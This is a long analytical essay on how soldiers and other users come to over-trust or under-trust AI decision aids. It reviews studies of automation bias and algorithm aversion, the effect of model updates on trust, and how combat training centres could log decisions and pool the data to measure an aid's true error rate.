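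The difference in checking seems small compared with the difference in errors, and the students' accounts of what they had seen may partly explain why. Of the 11 who followed the wrong diagnosis, six had skipped a necessary reading, but the other five had opened every one. Four of those five seem to have looked at the readings without taking in what they meant, and the fifth apparently saw that they contradicted the aid but sided with it anyway. If an exercise logged only whether soldiers opened the right screen, all five would count as careful.

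The share of people who follow a wrong diagnosis also varies a lot between experiments. It was 74% in the 2008 study of silent faults, but only 20% in 2010 among students who had never seen the aid fail. Participants in both experiments had practised diagnosing faults by hand, but those in 2010 had to pass a test of that skill before taking part, and they checked far more of the readings. Competence at the job without the aid may protect people as much as practice with its failures, though this is only a guess because the two experiments differed in other ways.

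These results seem to conflict with a well-known review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and affects experts as well as beginners. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment in which pilots used an aid to deal with ice on their aircraft. The pilots did better with the aid than without it when its advice was right, but worse when its advice was wrong, mostly because they followed it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it.

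The review is right if "prevented" means eliminated, since two of the 44 students whose aid had failed earlier still followed the wrong diagnosis. But it goes too far as a reason not to train people, because a fall from 20% to 5% would be useful in any headquarters if it lasted. It is much less certain that the fall would last, because the failure and the test came on the same day in both the 2008 study of silent faults and the 2010 study. Planted failures also distort trainees' sense of how common errors are, since an aid that fails on two faults in ten during practice may fail far less often in service.

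### When a better model makes a worse team

Even a unit that has practised every kind of failure has done so with one particular model, which developers may later replace. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied what happens when developers replace a model with a more accurate one. They introduced the idea that an update can be compatible or incompatible with the user's prior experience. An incompatible update makes errors where the old model was right, and so where experienced users have learned to trust it.

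A hypothetical example shows how a team can do worse after its software improves. An analyst works through 1,000 photographs, 700 of vehicles on open ground and 300 of vehicles under trees. Software labels each vehicle as military or civilian. The old model is right 95% of the time on open ground and 50% of the time under trees. The analyst has learned this, so they accept every label on open ground and use their own judgment under trees, where they are right 80% of the time. The new model is right 88% of the time on open ground and 90% of the time under trees.

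| Correct labels | Open ground (700) | Under trees (300) | Total (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model alone | 665 | 150 | 815 |
| New model alone | 616 | 270 | 886 |
| Analyst with old model | 665 | 240 | 905 |
| Analyst with new model, old habits | 616 | 240 | 856 |
| Analyst with new model, accepting everything | 616 | 270 | 886 |

The software gains 71 correct labels and the team loses 49. The improvement under trees is wasted because the analyst ignores the software there. If the analyst's habits stay the same, the change in the team's accuracy is

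*q*(*n* − *o*),

where *q* is the share of cases in which the analyst accepts the label, and *o* and *n* are the old and new models' accuracy on those cases. Here that is 0.7 × (0.88 − 0.95), or a loss of 4.9 percentage points. The model's overall accuracy does not appear in the formula at all.

Learning where the new model makes errors would recover some of the loss but not necessarily all of it. If the analyst is right only 85% of the time on open ground, the best simple policy is now to accept everything, which gives 886 correct labels, still fewer than the 905 before the update. Many of the new model's errors, unlike the old model's, fall where the analyst cannot correct them. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) describes performance that drops sharply after an update and eventually returns to its former level as users adjust, but the example shows that such a recovery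 depends on where the new errors are.

Developers could try to prevent the problem when they train the update. Bansal and colleagues found that standard machine-learning methods did not produce compatible updates on three high-stakes classification tasks. They proposed a training objective that penalises new errors more heavily than errors the old model already made. A developer can then trade some accuracy for compatibility, or sometimes get a model that is better on both than standard training would produce. In the example, the trade would mean accepting a smaller gain under trees to keep more of the old accuracy on open ground.

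### How many right answers an update breaks

Language models show the same pattern. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measure the negative flip rate, which is the share of the old model's right answers that the new model gets wrong. In the vehicle example this rate is at least 49 out of 815, or 6%. It is higher if the new model also got some photographs right that the old model got wrong, because the totals show only the net change.

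Sheng and Lu compared old and new versions of several small open models on general knowledge, mathematics and programming. One version of Qwen, a Chinese model, correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor chose the howler monkey. On one set of programming problems, each new version failed 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 problems that its predecessor had solved. The new errors were not confined to the questions that were hardest for the old model or that it had answered with the least confidence, so a user who watches the old model's weak spots will miss some of them.

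They also looked for a signal that could warn of a flip. The new model's confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparing the two models' probabilities helped more often with harder mathematics and programming. Some signals could identify risky questions to send back to the old model, but computing these signals requires access to a model's internal workings, which companies selling closed models do not usually give.

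Commercial models have the problem too. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search, a task somewhat like sifting intelligence reports. With one set of instructions, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini got wrong 28.0% of the judgments that the older GPT-4o Mini had got right. With another set, it got 11.5% of them wrong. Smaller updates within a generation could be more stable. Llama 3.1 got wrong 6.7% of the judgments that Llama 3 had got right. However, going back from 3.1 to 3 lost 21.8% of the newer model's correct judgments. A unit that dislikes an update therefore cannot assume that restoring the old version will cause no problems once people are used to the new one.

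### Noticing that the aid has changed

*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* uses the term "update opacity" for users' inability to see how an update has changed a model's reasoning. It argues that the problem is worst for people who know the old version well and feel confident about it. New recruits may have less trouble because they have no habits from the old version to unlearn.

Feedback after the change may not be enough to correct those habits quickly. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, researchers varied an aid's reliability between blocks of trials and gave participants immediate feedback on their performance. The aid's initial reliability affected how much participants trusted it, but their trust did not follow the later changes, even though their performance rose and fell with the aid's reliability.

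Showing people what has changed seems to work better. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), participants corrected the moves of a software agent that collected coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. The system then offered an updated version, which was sometimes worse, and participants had been warned that this could happen. One group only received a notice of each update. The others watched the old and new versions side by side on the same board as before, on a random board, or on a board chosen because the two versions' scores differed most.

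The board with the greatest difference helped people most in judging whether an update was an improvement, especially when it was not. It also counteracted their tendency to assume that their own coaching had helped. Soldiers who receive an update from a supplier have not coached the aid themselves, so they may be less inclined to assume it is an improvement, or they may assume so anyway because the software is newer.

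None of these studies followed a military unit through a change of model. They also don't show how often armed forces replace the models in fielded systems, or what retraining they give when they do. The time retraining would take is easier to estimate. If an aid makes 50 recommendations a day and is right 95% of the time, a unit would need about ten days of exercises to see 25 errors. An update that changes the situations in which the aid makes errors could make much of that experience out of date.

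Trainers could shorten this considerably by choosing cases on which the old and new models disagree. The models must disagree whenever the old one was right and the new one is wrong, so these cases include every new error. If the update in the vehicle example changed as few labels as the totals allow, the two models would disagree on 169 of the 1,000 photographs. Of these, 49 would be new errors on open ground and 120 would be corrected errors under trees. The analyst could go through all 169 in a few hours, if someone had kept the old model and knew what the vehicles really were.

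## Cadets and soldiers deciding whether to follow a recommendation

Most participants in the experiments described so far were students or people recruited online. Soldiers may behave differently, since they train to decide under pressure and expect to answer for the results. Three studies gave simulated military aids to officer cadets or serving personnel. American cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians did, Israeli personnel trusted an AI's target information less than a human officer's, and Australian cadets seem to have ignored their aid. None of the studies trained people with an aid and then measured the effect, although at least one news report presented the American study as showing that training works.

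### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point with 702 civilians. The civilians came from an earlier survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, which *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used to study the same task. To match the cadets, the researchers kept only respondents aged 25 or under who had attended university.

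Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an adversary's. A guide showed three features to compare: the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. Participants began with five practice trials with clear pictures and no time limit, and learned immediately whether each answer was correct.

Participants then completed ten test scenarios, five easier ones followed by five harder ones. They had 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft, and in the harder scenarios one of the three features could be hidden completely. They gave a first answer, saw an adviser's recommendation, and could then keep or change their answer. The screen described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and said it had either undergone extensive testing and training for the task or was still undergoing it. In one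 of the nine experimental conditions, the adviser could not be reached and the first answer stood.

The advice was right in four of the other eight conditions and wrong in four. The researchers chose between right and wrong advice at random, so the adviser's errors had no pattern that anyone could learn. Participants could catch an error only by identifying the aircraft correctly. Kahn and colleagues therefore based their main comparison on AI advice in the easier scenarios, where participants could see enough to check it.

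| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed answer to follow wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

Only the first difference is statistically significant. The percentages appear to be shares of all trials, including those with correct advice, which makes following wrong advice look rarer than it was. When Kahn and colleagues modelled only the trials with wrong advice, they estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%.

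The figures for rejecting right advice are harder to interpret, because the cadets' 229 rejections probably include many cases in which a cadet had already given the right answer and kept it. The AI was right on about half of the cadets' 516 trials, or roughly 258. If all 229 rejections were real disagreements, the cadets' first answers were wrong for nearly nine in ten of those aircraft, yet they had identified 77% correctly in practice. Participants did see recommendations that agreed with them. On the paper's sample screen, an analyst calls an aircraft friendly after the participant has said the same.

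If so, 44.4% and 45.1% are poor estimates of how often either group overrode right advice, and they do not support the paper's conclusion that people were more likely to discount right advice than to accept wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues describe the measure as a proxy that cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

In a stricter analysis from the earlier survey, Horowitz and Kahn compared how often AI advice led people to correct a wrong answer with how often it led them to abandon a right one. Among people who had scored below 60% in practice, corrections rose from about 50% to nearly 70% of these changes as their background in AI increased. The same comparison for the cadets would show much more clearly whether they were good at judging advice or merely slow to take it.

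Cadets changed their answers more often when the screen described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of the time) than when it described the adviser as still in testing (4.6%). Civilians changed theirs about equally often in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). The paper's summary tables give overall rates about twice as high for both groups, so the comparisons are more dependable than the rates themselves. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to the cadets.

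Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Relying more on equipment that has passed its tests is a sensible rule. In the experiment, however, the well-tested adviser was wrong as often as the other one, and participants got no feedback that would have let them find out. The cadets were trusting what the researchers told them about the testing. In service, they would be trusting that whoever tested the system did so in conditions like the ones they face.

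### Did West Point's training make the difference?

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) credits the cadets' results to the academy's teaching. West Point teaches all its cadets something about AI, and its theme for the 2024–25 academic year was "The Human and the Machine". Kahn and colleagues also favour this explanation but write that they "cannot definitively prove" it. Horowitz told Defense One that training "could be effective" and that the cadets' training was probably not representative of the military as a whole.

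The cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, and they differed from the civilians in many ways besides their training. The cadets were all at an American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. Women made up 28% of the cadets and 57% of the civilians, and 59% of the cadets had studied science or engineering, compared with 36% of the civilians. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited completed the survey, which earned them a tiny amount of course credit.

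The most important difference may be that the cadets were better at the task. They identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the civilians, which is barely better than guessing. People who can't tell the aircraft apart have good reason to take advice, and they would have learned from the practice feedback that they were doing badly. In the nine-country survey, people who got every practice trial wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score. The spacecraft experiments also hinted that being good at a job without the aid protects people from its mistakes.

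Kahn and colleagues address this with a regression that adjusts for practice accuracy, attitudes to AI, background in AI, age and sex. The cadets' odds of following wrong advice were still only about 40% of the civilians', and practice accuracy did not significantly predict who followed it. The adjustment is reasonable but incomplete, because five practice trials measure skill crudely and adjusting for them removes only part of any difference in ability. Background in AI was no better a predictor than practice accuracy, which counts somewhat against the theory that knowing about AI protected the cadets.

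Timing is another problem, because the civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025. Kahn and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that identifying aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology, that the average person's understanding of AI may not have changed much, and that the most important difference between the groups is the cadets' training. In the third argument, they assume what the comparison is supposed to show. The second may be true, but they also say that some of the cadets' greater background in AI is undoubtedly due to the spread of AI tools since 2022.

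Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that such a change could matter. They estimated that people with the least background in AI changed their answers after its advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Three years of using chatbots could therefore have made the civilians either more or less likely to change their answers.

The cadets might also be more inclined to stick to their first answers. They changed their answers less often than civilians did when the recommendation came from a human analyst (6.1% against 11.1%), as well as when it came from an AI. Military training, the kind of person who applies to West Point, or justified confidence in their ability to recognise aircraft could explain this without any skill at judging an AI.

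The practice trials could not have taught that skill either, because participants never practised deciding whether to accept or override the adviser. They practised only identifying aircraft, with accurate and immediate feedback on their own answers. Horowitz and Kahn intended this feedback to show people how good they were at the task. A participant could finish practice knowing that they recognised four aircraft in five but having learned nothing about when the adviser would be wrong. Practice was a fairly kind environment for learning to identify aircraft, although the test added time pressure and hidden features.

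### Approving strikes with a replica of a real system

The second study, *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2026), used a decision much closer to combat. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI system that recommends military targets and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, which appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

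In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) discusses a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI system. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, which Shereshevsky notes legal and ethical scholars often assume without testing. Shereshevsky calls it a single study with clear limitations.

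A lower approval rate for AI information is not necessarily a mistake. Suppose an officer believes that human analysts are right about a target 90% of the time and the AI 80% of the time. If striking a wrong target is twice as bad as sparing a real one, the officer should approve any target that is more than 67% likely to be real, which includes targets from both sources. If many civilians are nearby and a wrong strike is six times as bad as sparing a real target, the threshold rises to 86%, and the officer should approve only the human analysts' targets. The approval rates differ only in the second case, although the officer's opinion of the AI is the same in both.

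Whether the officer's opinion is correct depends on how accurate the two sources are, which approval rates don't measure. So algorithm aversion in this study means preferring a human source, while elsewhere it means overriding correct advice. Researchers would need to know which targets were real to tell whether the Israeli personnel were too cautious. The participants could learn this themselves only if someone showed them which targets were real, including those of the strikes they turned down.

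According to Shereshevsky, the gap between the two sources disappeared when participants received more detailed information. According to the more cautiously worded abstract, "explainable AI" features, which show some of the basis for a recommendation, reduced the aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. A commenter on Schneier on Security described the added information in the second experiment as three points of source data for each strike.

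This could be a real improvement, because an officer can check the source data. But people can become more willing to accept advice without getting better at judging it, as the car buyers did when they saw extra opinions from their AI. Only a test that included some bad targets would show how explanations affect targeting errors.

### Cadets who trusted their own eyes

The Australian experiment did include wrong information. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, 81 officer cadets played the gunner of a remote weapon protecting soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared, sometimes carrying a gun and sometimes a phone or camera. Cadets could click a mouse to shoot, but their orders required them to identify hostile intent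 first. Some clips had labels like those of real object-recognition software, and the researchers had made some of the labels wrong.

The labels made no detectable difference to the cadets' decisions. Dobos and colleagues suggest this was because the cadets were confident in what they could see for themselves. With only 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect, and the researchers warn against assuming that AI will make no difference in battle.

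By ignoring the labels, the cadets avoided being misled by the wrong ones but lost any help the right ones could have given. That loss is small when a person can see a rifle clearly and much larger when the software can detect something the person cannot. The Israeli personnel had no clip of the target to watch and had to decide how much to believe a source. This may be part of the reason the source mattered to them and the labels did not matter to the Australians, although the experiments also differed in their participants, stakes and measures.

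### When more suspicion lowers accuracy

International guidance mostly addresses people trusting AI too much. Kahn and colleagues quote the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. It asks states to train personnel to understand what their systems can and cannot do, and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". A May 2025 draft text from a United Nations group on autonomous weapons also calls for measures against automation bias. Neither passage mentions algorithm aversion. Understanding a system's capabilities should help with both errors, but a trainer who measures only automation bias may never notice algorithm aversion.

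Training can reduce automation bias by making people better at recognising errors or by making them more suspicious of all advice. For example, a crew would have become more suspicious if, after a course on AI failures, it overrode twice as much wrong advice as before but three times as much right advice.

| | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice overridden | 30% | 60% |
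| Right advice overridden | 5% | 15% |
| Correct decisions if the AI is right 50% of the time | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Correct decisions if the AI is right 90% of the time | 88.5% | 82.5% |

The course helps if the AI is right less than 75% of the time and does harm if the AI is right more often. An evaluation like the West Point experiment, with advice that is wrong half the time, would find that the course worked. But in the field, with an AI that is right more than 75% of the time, the same crew would make more mistakes than if they had not taken the course.

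Commanders who consider wrong acceptances much more harmful than wrong overrides might still want the course. With the better AI, the course cuts wrong acceptances from 7 to 4 per 100 decisions and raises wrong overrides from 4.5 to 13.5. But wrong overrides can also kill people. The USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew, by Kahn and colleagues' account, rejected a correct identification.

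A course on an AI's failures could leave algorithm aversion unchanged even if it made nobody more suspicious. Studying those failures gives people reasons to doubt the AI, but to accept correct advice that contradicts their first impression, they need to recognise when they themselves are likely to be wrong. Trainers could teach this with cases where the AI is right and most people's first answers are wrong. A programme that collects only the AI's errors would omit these cases.

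### Testing an exercise properly

To test whether exercises teach appropriate reliance, researchers would have to randomly assign soldiers from the same units to different kinds of training. One group could work with the aid and see the correct answer after every decision, whether they had accepted or overridden the advice. A second could use the same aid for the same amount of time without seeing the answers, and a third could get only a classroom briefing. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of feedback, and comparing them with the third would show whether practice added anything to instruction.

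The researchers would also need to measure each soldier's skill without the aid, using many more than five trials. They could record the soldier's judgment before and after the advice appeared, then count only the cases where the soldier's first judgment differed from the AI's. That would separate real overrides from answers that soldiers just kept. But committing to a first answer may make people more reluctant to change it, so if the real system shows its recommendation at once, part of the test should too. The test should also include cases where a needed alert is missing, because the West Point experiment could not measure failures to act. A second test with new cases some weeks later would show how much of the learning had lasted.

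Such a trial would be fairly large. Suppose researchers wanted to detect a fall in the share of wrong advice followed from 18% to 8%, about the gap between the civilians and the cadets. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance level, they would need about 170 wrong recommendations in each group. If the AI was right 95% of the time, each group would need about 3,500 recommendations in total, or 70 soldiers making 50 decisions each. The real number would be higher, because decisions by the same soldier tend to be alike. If the advice was wrong half the time, seven soldiers could meet as many errors, but they would be practising with a far worse aid than any army is likely to want.

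## Combat training centres: recording decisions and counting the AI's errors

The US Army already has four combat training centres where it could run such a trial. At one of them, the National Training Center at Fort Irwin, California, units have fought mock battles against a resident opposing force since the early 1980s, on a desert range larger than Rhode Island. *How the Army's training 'crucible' bases are changing* (White, 2026) describes a visit, called a rotation, as 14 days in which a brigade-sized force seizes ground, defends it and deals with problems set by the planners.

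Of all military exercises, those at combat training centres probably come closest to a kind learning environment, because the staff can find out what happened. At Fort Irwin, they can look up what was in a wood that the gunners decided not to shell, which nobody may ever learn in a real battle.

### From umpires to lasers

Morrison and Meliza (1999), in *Foundations of the After Action Review Process*, describe how umpires used to decide who had won a mock assault by weighing things like the attackers' numbers, speed and noise. The senior umpire lectured the unit on its mistakes only some time later, and nobody could show that the feedback was accurate. Soldiers often resented the lecture because it rested on opinion.

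In 1973 the Army introduced a cheap way to settle who had shot whom. Soldiers wore numbers on their helmets and had telescopes on their rifles. To score a hit, a soldier read an opponent's number through the telescope, fired a blank and reported the number to a controller. Lasers followed in 1980. The weapon fires a beam, and sensors on the target register a hit at once. The National Training Center added instruments that track vehicles. It also added observer-controllers, experienced officers and sergeants who accompany the unit.

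The after-action review, which replaced the lecture, takes place right after a short exercise or during a break in a long one. It lasts 30 to 45 minutes for a platoon and about two hours for a battalion. An observer-controller asks what happened, why it happened and how the unit could do better, and the soldiers work out the answers among themselves. Members of the opposing force may join in and explain how the exercise looked from their side.

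In an example from Morrison and Meliza, the enemy destroys a tank platoon as it crosses open ground. The company establishes that another platoon should have been covering it but reached its position late, and then looks for a better way to coordinate the two. The players in the simulated naval battle had no such help in working out what had gone wrong, and they often changed the wrong decisions.

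### How much the training helps

The Army Research Institute's *REALTRAIN Validation for Rifle Squads* compared conventionally trained squads with squads that had trained using simulated shooting, before the laser system existed. The squads that had used simulated shooting completed more of their missions, took fewer casualties and inflicted more, in both attack and defence. However, these tests were themselves exercises. Morrison and Meliza note that researchers did not evaluate the after-action review separately, so it is unclear how much the review added to the effect of the simulated shooting.

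The best-known evidence from combat comes from the Navy's Topgun school, which opened in late 1968 and trained fighter crews against aircraft that resembled North Vietnamese MiGs. *US Combat Training, Operational Art, and Strategic Competence* (Watts, 2008) compares two 13-month periods. Before Topgun, the Navy's F-4 crews shot down three MiGs and lost six of their own aircraft. From January 1972 to January 1973, they shot down 24 and lost two. Watts considers the comparison about as close to a controlled experiment as combat offers and credits Topgun with most of the improvement.

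The Air Force, which had not reformed its training in time, provides a rough comparison group. In the later period it shot down 48 MiGs and lost 24 aircraft, a ratio of 2 to 1 against the Navy's 12 to 1 (Angevine 2020, *Adapting to Disruption*). But the Navy also had better missiles. Its newest heat-seeking Sidewinder made 23 kills in 50 firings, while a new Air Force version made four in 31 attempts. Angevine still thinks training was the main difference. That seems likely, but the missiles must account for some of the gap.

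The evidence for the National Training Center itself is thinner. *Historical Musings on Cost/Benefit Analysis of Military Training* (Stanley Horowitz, 2012; not the Horowitz of the West Point study) describes a study in which brigades that had driven more miles in training before they arrived performed better at the centre. The study had only seven observations, and it measured the value of training at home, not what the centre added.

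GAO's *Military Readiness* (1999), a report by Congress's audit agency, found that 83% of the battalion commanders who answered its survey considered their exercises very useful. But the Army did not know how much the exercises improved proficiency. Units at Fort Irwin had been making many of the same mistakes since 1994, and staff turnover was one likely reason. Within 90 days of a rotation, 56% of the battalions had lost their intelligence officer and 57% their operations officer. If those officers had learned how an AI system tended to behave, their units would have lost that knowledge.

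### Hay's proposal

Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that the Army should put AI into training-centre rotations and study how soldiers use it. He compares AI to the M16 rifle, which the Army issued in Vietnam with no cleaning kits and little training. The rifles jammed in firefights, and soldiers stopped trusting them.

Hay worries that commanders will follow an AI because this is easier to defend than using their own judgment, that they will accept its output without checking, and that their own thinking will weaken from disuse. He cites NASA experiments in which flight crews used either paper checklists or electronic ones with automated cues. When the cues were wrong, crews with electronic checklists followed them more often and talked less before deciding.

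Hay argues that civilian studies cannot reproduce the exhaustion, danger and broken communications of combat. He proposes experiments at the centres that vary stress, fatigue and tempo and compare ways of presenting the AI's advice, such as confidence scores, ranked lists and coloured indicators. For example, a sleep-deprived unit might make many more errors with an AI than a rested one.

This is a sensible use of the centres, since few other places can exhaust a whole brigade and still establish where the enemy was. But Hay's three worries all concern relying on AI too much, and an exhausted soldier might instead override the AI's good advice. The Army would need a record of individual decisions to measure both errors, and Hay does not describe one.

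### What to record

The laser system records who hit whom, but it cannot show that a gunner held fire because the software had labelled a tank friendly. Observers may not know this either. Morrison and Meliza reported in 1999 that observers had followed units by listening to their radios, but that much of the information had moved to screens inside vehicles, where it was difficult or impossible to monitor. The Modern War Institute's *Updating the After Action Review*, by an officer at the Army's newest centre, says that leaders still struggle to quantify what they discuss in reviews. The decision-support software would therefore have to record these decisions itself.

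To teach reliance, a decision log needs at least four entries for each case: the user's judgment before seeing the advice, the advice with its stated confidence, the user's final choice, and the ground truth from exercise control, the staff who run the battle. Some hypothetical entries for vehicle labels might look like this:

| First judgment | AI's advice | Final choice | Ground truth | Result |
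|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | Hostile, 96% | Hostile | Hostile | They agreed, so no test of reliance |
| Friendly | Hostile, 91% | Hostile | Hostile | Correct acceptance |
| Friendly | Hostile, 88% | Hostile | Friendly | Wrong acceptance |
| Friendly | Hostile, 62% | Friendly | Friendly | Correct override |
| Hostile | Friendly, 93% | Hostile | Friendly | Wrong override |

The first two rows would look the same without the first column, and the West Point figures for rejecting correct advice had this problem. Recording the stated confidence lets trainers check whether errors are more common when the score is low. The log should also include the time and the model version, because vehicles move and suppliers update their software.

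Asking soldiers for a first judgment every time would slow them down, so the software could ask for one in a random fifth of decisions. Missed alerts must be handled separately, because when the aid gives no alert, the user has nothing to accept or override. After the battle, exercise control could list the enemy vehicles that the aid never marked and check whether anyone had spotted them.

Trainers would also need to choose carefully which decisions to discuss. Reviews naturally focus on disasters, such as a platoon driving into an ambush because someone accepted a wrong label, while an override that wasted 20 minutes may never come up. If reviews covered only the acceptances that ended badly, soldiers would hear one-sided evidence against the AI, even though the log was complete. Trainers could avoid this by also discussing a random sample of decisions.

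Who reads the log also matters. The Army designed the after-action review to be free of blame so that soldiers would speak openly. If wrong overrides went into officers' personnel files, officers would have a reason to side with the AI whenever in doubt, which is Hay's first worry.

### Questions with an answer

Exercise control can supply ground truth for questions of fact, such as whether a vehicle is hostile or how many tanks are behind a ridge. It can do this for the sites a unit rejected as well as for those it attacked, so feedback need not be selective.

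Even these answers can mislead soldiers about an AI's accuracy. According to GAO, the opposing force used vehicles altered to look foreign. An image classifier trained on real enemy tanks might recognise one of these as an American vehicle in disguise. The exercise would count that correct identification as an error, and soldiers would learn to distrust the classifier for a mistake it might never make in war.

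Exercise control can also check some predictions against the enemy's plan, which is rarely available in war. It could ask the opposing commander to write down the intended route before the software predicts where the enemy will attack. If the unit then blocks that route and the enemy goes elsewhere, the note still shows whether the prediction matched the plan at the time.

If a unit attacks at dawn instead of waiting for reinforcements, nobody sees how waiting would have turned out. Winning does not prove that the AI's advice was good, so the log should keep such decisions separate from questions of fact. Trainers can give expert feedback on these decisions, as they would have to for AI-written battle plans.

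### Two errors in a fortnight

Suppose an intelligence officer makes 40 logged decisions during a rotation, using an aid that is right 95% of the time. On average, the aid will be wrong twice. The chance that it makes no errors is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, and the chance that it makes at most one is about 40%. An officer who saw no errors might conclude that the aid was perfect, even if the feedback was accurate, prompt and complete.

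Two errors do not reveal much about the aid's accuracy either. An aid that was right only 90% of the time would still have a 22% chance of making two errors or fewer. Say the supplier promises 95%, and the unit wants to know whether the true figure is 90%. It will accept a 5% risk of wrongly condemning a sound aid and wants an 80% chance of catching a poor one. The standard formula for the number of decisions is

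*n* = [(1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.84 × √(0.90 × 0.10)) / 0.05]² ≈ 185.

1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution for the 5% risk (in a two-sided test) and the 80% chance. The 0.05 at the end is the difference between the two accuracies. At 40 decisions a rotation, the officer would need five rotations. GAO reported that active units based in the United States went to a centre about once every 18 months, so the fifth rotation would come six years after the first. By then the officer would have changed jobs and the supplier would probably have changed the model.

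Learning when the aid is wrong usually takes longer. The table applies the same standards to detecting a difference in the aid's error rate between vehicles in the open and vehicles under trees, assuming half the decisions concern each.

| What the unit wants to detect | Decisions needed | Rotations at 40 decisions each |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy is 90%, not 95% | About 185 | 5 |
| Accuracy is 95% in the open and 90% under trees | About 870 | 22 |
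| Accuracy is 98% in the open and 80% under trees | About 95 | 3 |

An officer would therefore notice a glaring weakness fairly soon, but might not notice a moderate one in a whole career. These figures also assume that the officer already suspects that trees affect the aid's accuracy. Someone who starts with no idea has to search through many possible cues, and two errors will suggest many false ones. Suppose ten unrelated features, such as haze or a nearby road, each appear in half the pictures and have nothing to do with the aid's accuracy. There is a 94% chance that at least one of them will appear in both of the pictures that the aid got wrong.

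Forty decisions is only an assumption, and some soldiers might make many more. White reports that the number of drones in a rotation at Hohenfels, the Army's centre in Germany, rose from about 400 to almost 2,000 within a year. More drones could mean far more pictures to label. An officer who made 400 decisions would expect to see 20 AI errors, if exercise control could establish the truth for every picture.

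### Many short cases

Units on a rotation spend most of their time on things other than AI advice, such as moving, resupplying and repairing vehicles. Trainers could take the decisions from the battle and present them one after another on a computer. At 30 seconds each, 500 cases would take a little over four hours and include about 25 AI errors, roughly as many as participants saw in the dots task.

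The idea of spreading the centres' methods by computer dates back to at least 2003, when the Defense Science Board's *Training for Future Conflicts* backed a research programme to use ordinary computers for similar training in thinking and deciding. The report credited the centres with a tenfold improvement in some forces' competence but warned that skills fade without frequent practice. Stanley Horowitz writes that, in some studies, an extra hour in a simulator may have improved the accuracy of bombing and airdrops more than an extra hour of flying.

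Trainers could save more time by raising the error rate. If half the labels were wrong, trainees would see 25 errors in 25 minutes, but the planted failures would make errors seem more common than they are. Suppose a trainee who has practised on these cases is 80% sure that a label is wrong, which is odds of 4 to 1. In service, the aid is wrong only once for every 19 times it is right, so by Bayes' rule the odds should be 4 to 19, or a 17% chance that the label is wrong. A trainee who has learned the right cues may therefore still override the aid far too often.

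Trainers would therefore have to tell trainees the aid's real error rate and end the training with cases in which the aid errs at that rate. Short cases also lack the fatigue and confusion that Hay wants to study. They suit the early stages of learning, and a rotation afterwards could test whether trainees can still use the skill after a week of poor sleep.

### Pooling the record

No officer can discover the AI's real error rate in one rotation, but the Army could by combining everyone's logs. GAO counted 123 active-duty battalions that trained at the centres in fiscal year 1998. If each had logged 40 decisions with an aid that was right 95% of the time, the Army would have collected 4,920 decisions and about 246 errors that year. If the decisions had been split evenly between open ground and trees, it could have gathered the 870 in the table in under three months.

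The centres also differ in terrain. Fort Irwin is desert, the centre at Fort Polk in Louisiana has swamps and dense forest, and Hohenfels has wooded hills. Trainers could tell a unit bound for a forest how often the aid fails in forests, instead of giving it an average drawn mostly from desert exercises. The errors would also supply material for the short cases.

The Army has managed such data poorly in the past. In 1999, GAO found that each centre had its own contractor and proprietary software, so nobody could combine their results. About 90% of the data from the instruments never reached the Army's archive, where it would have been unreadable anyway. The Army had a plan to fix this for about $2 million but did not fund it, although the centres cost about $1 billion a year. A decision log today would run into the same problems if each centre or supplier chose its own format.

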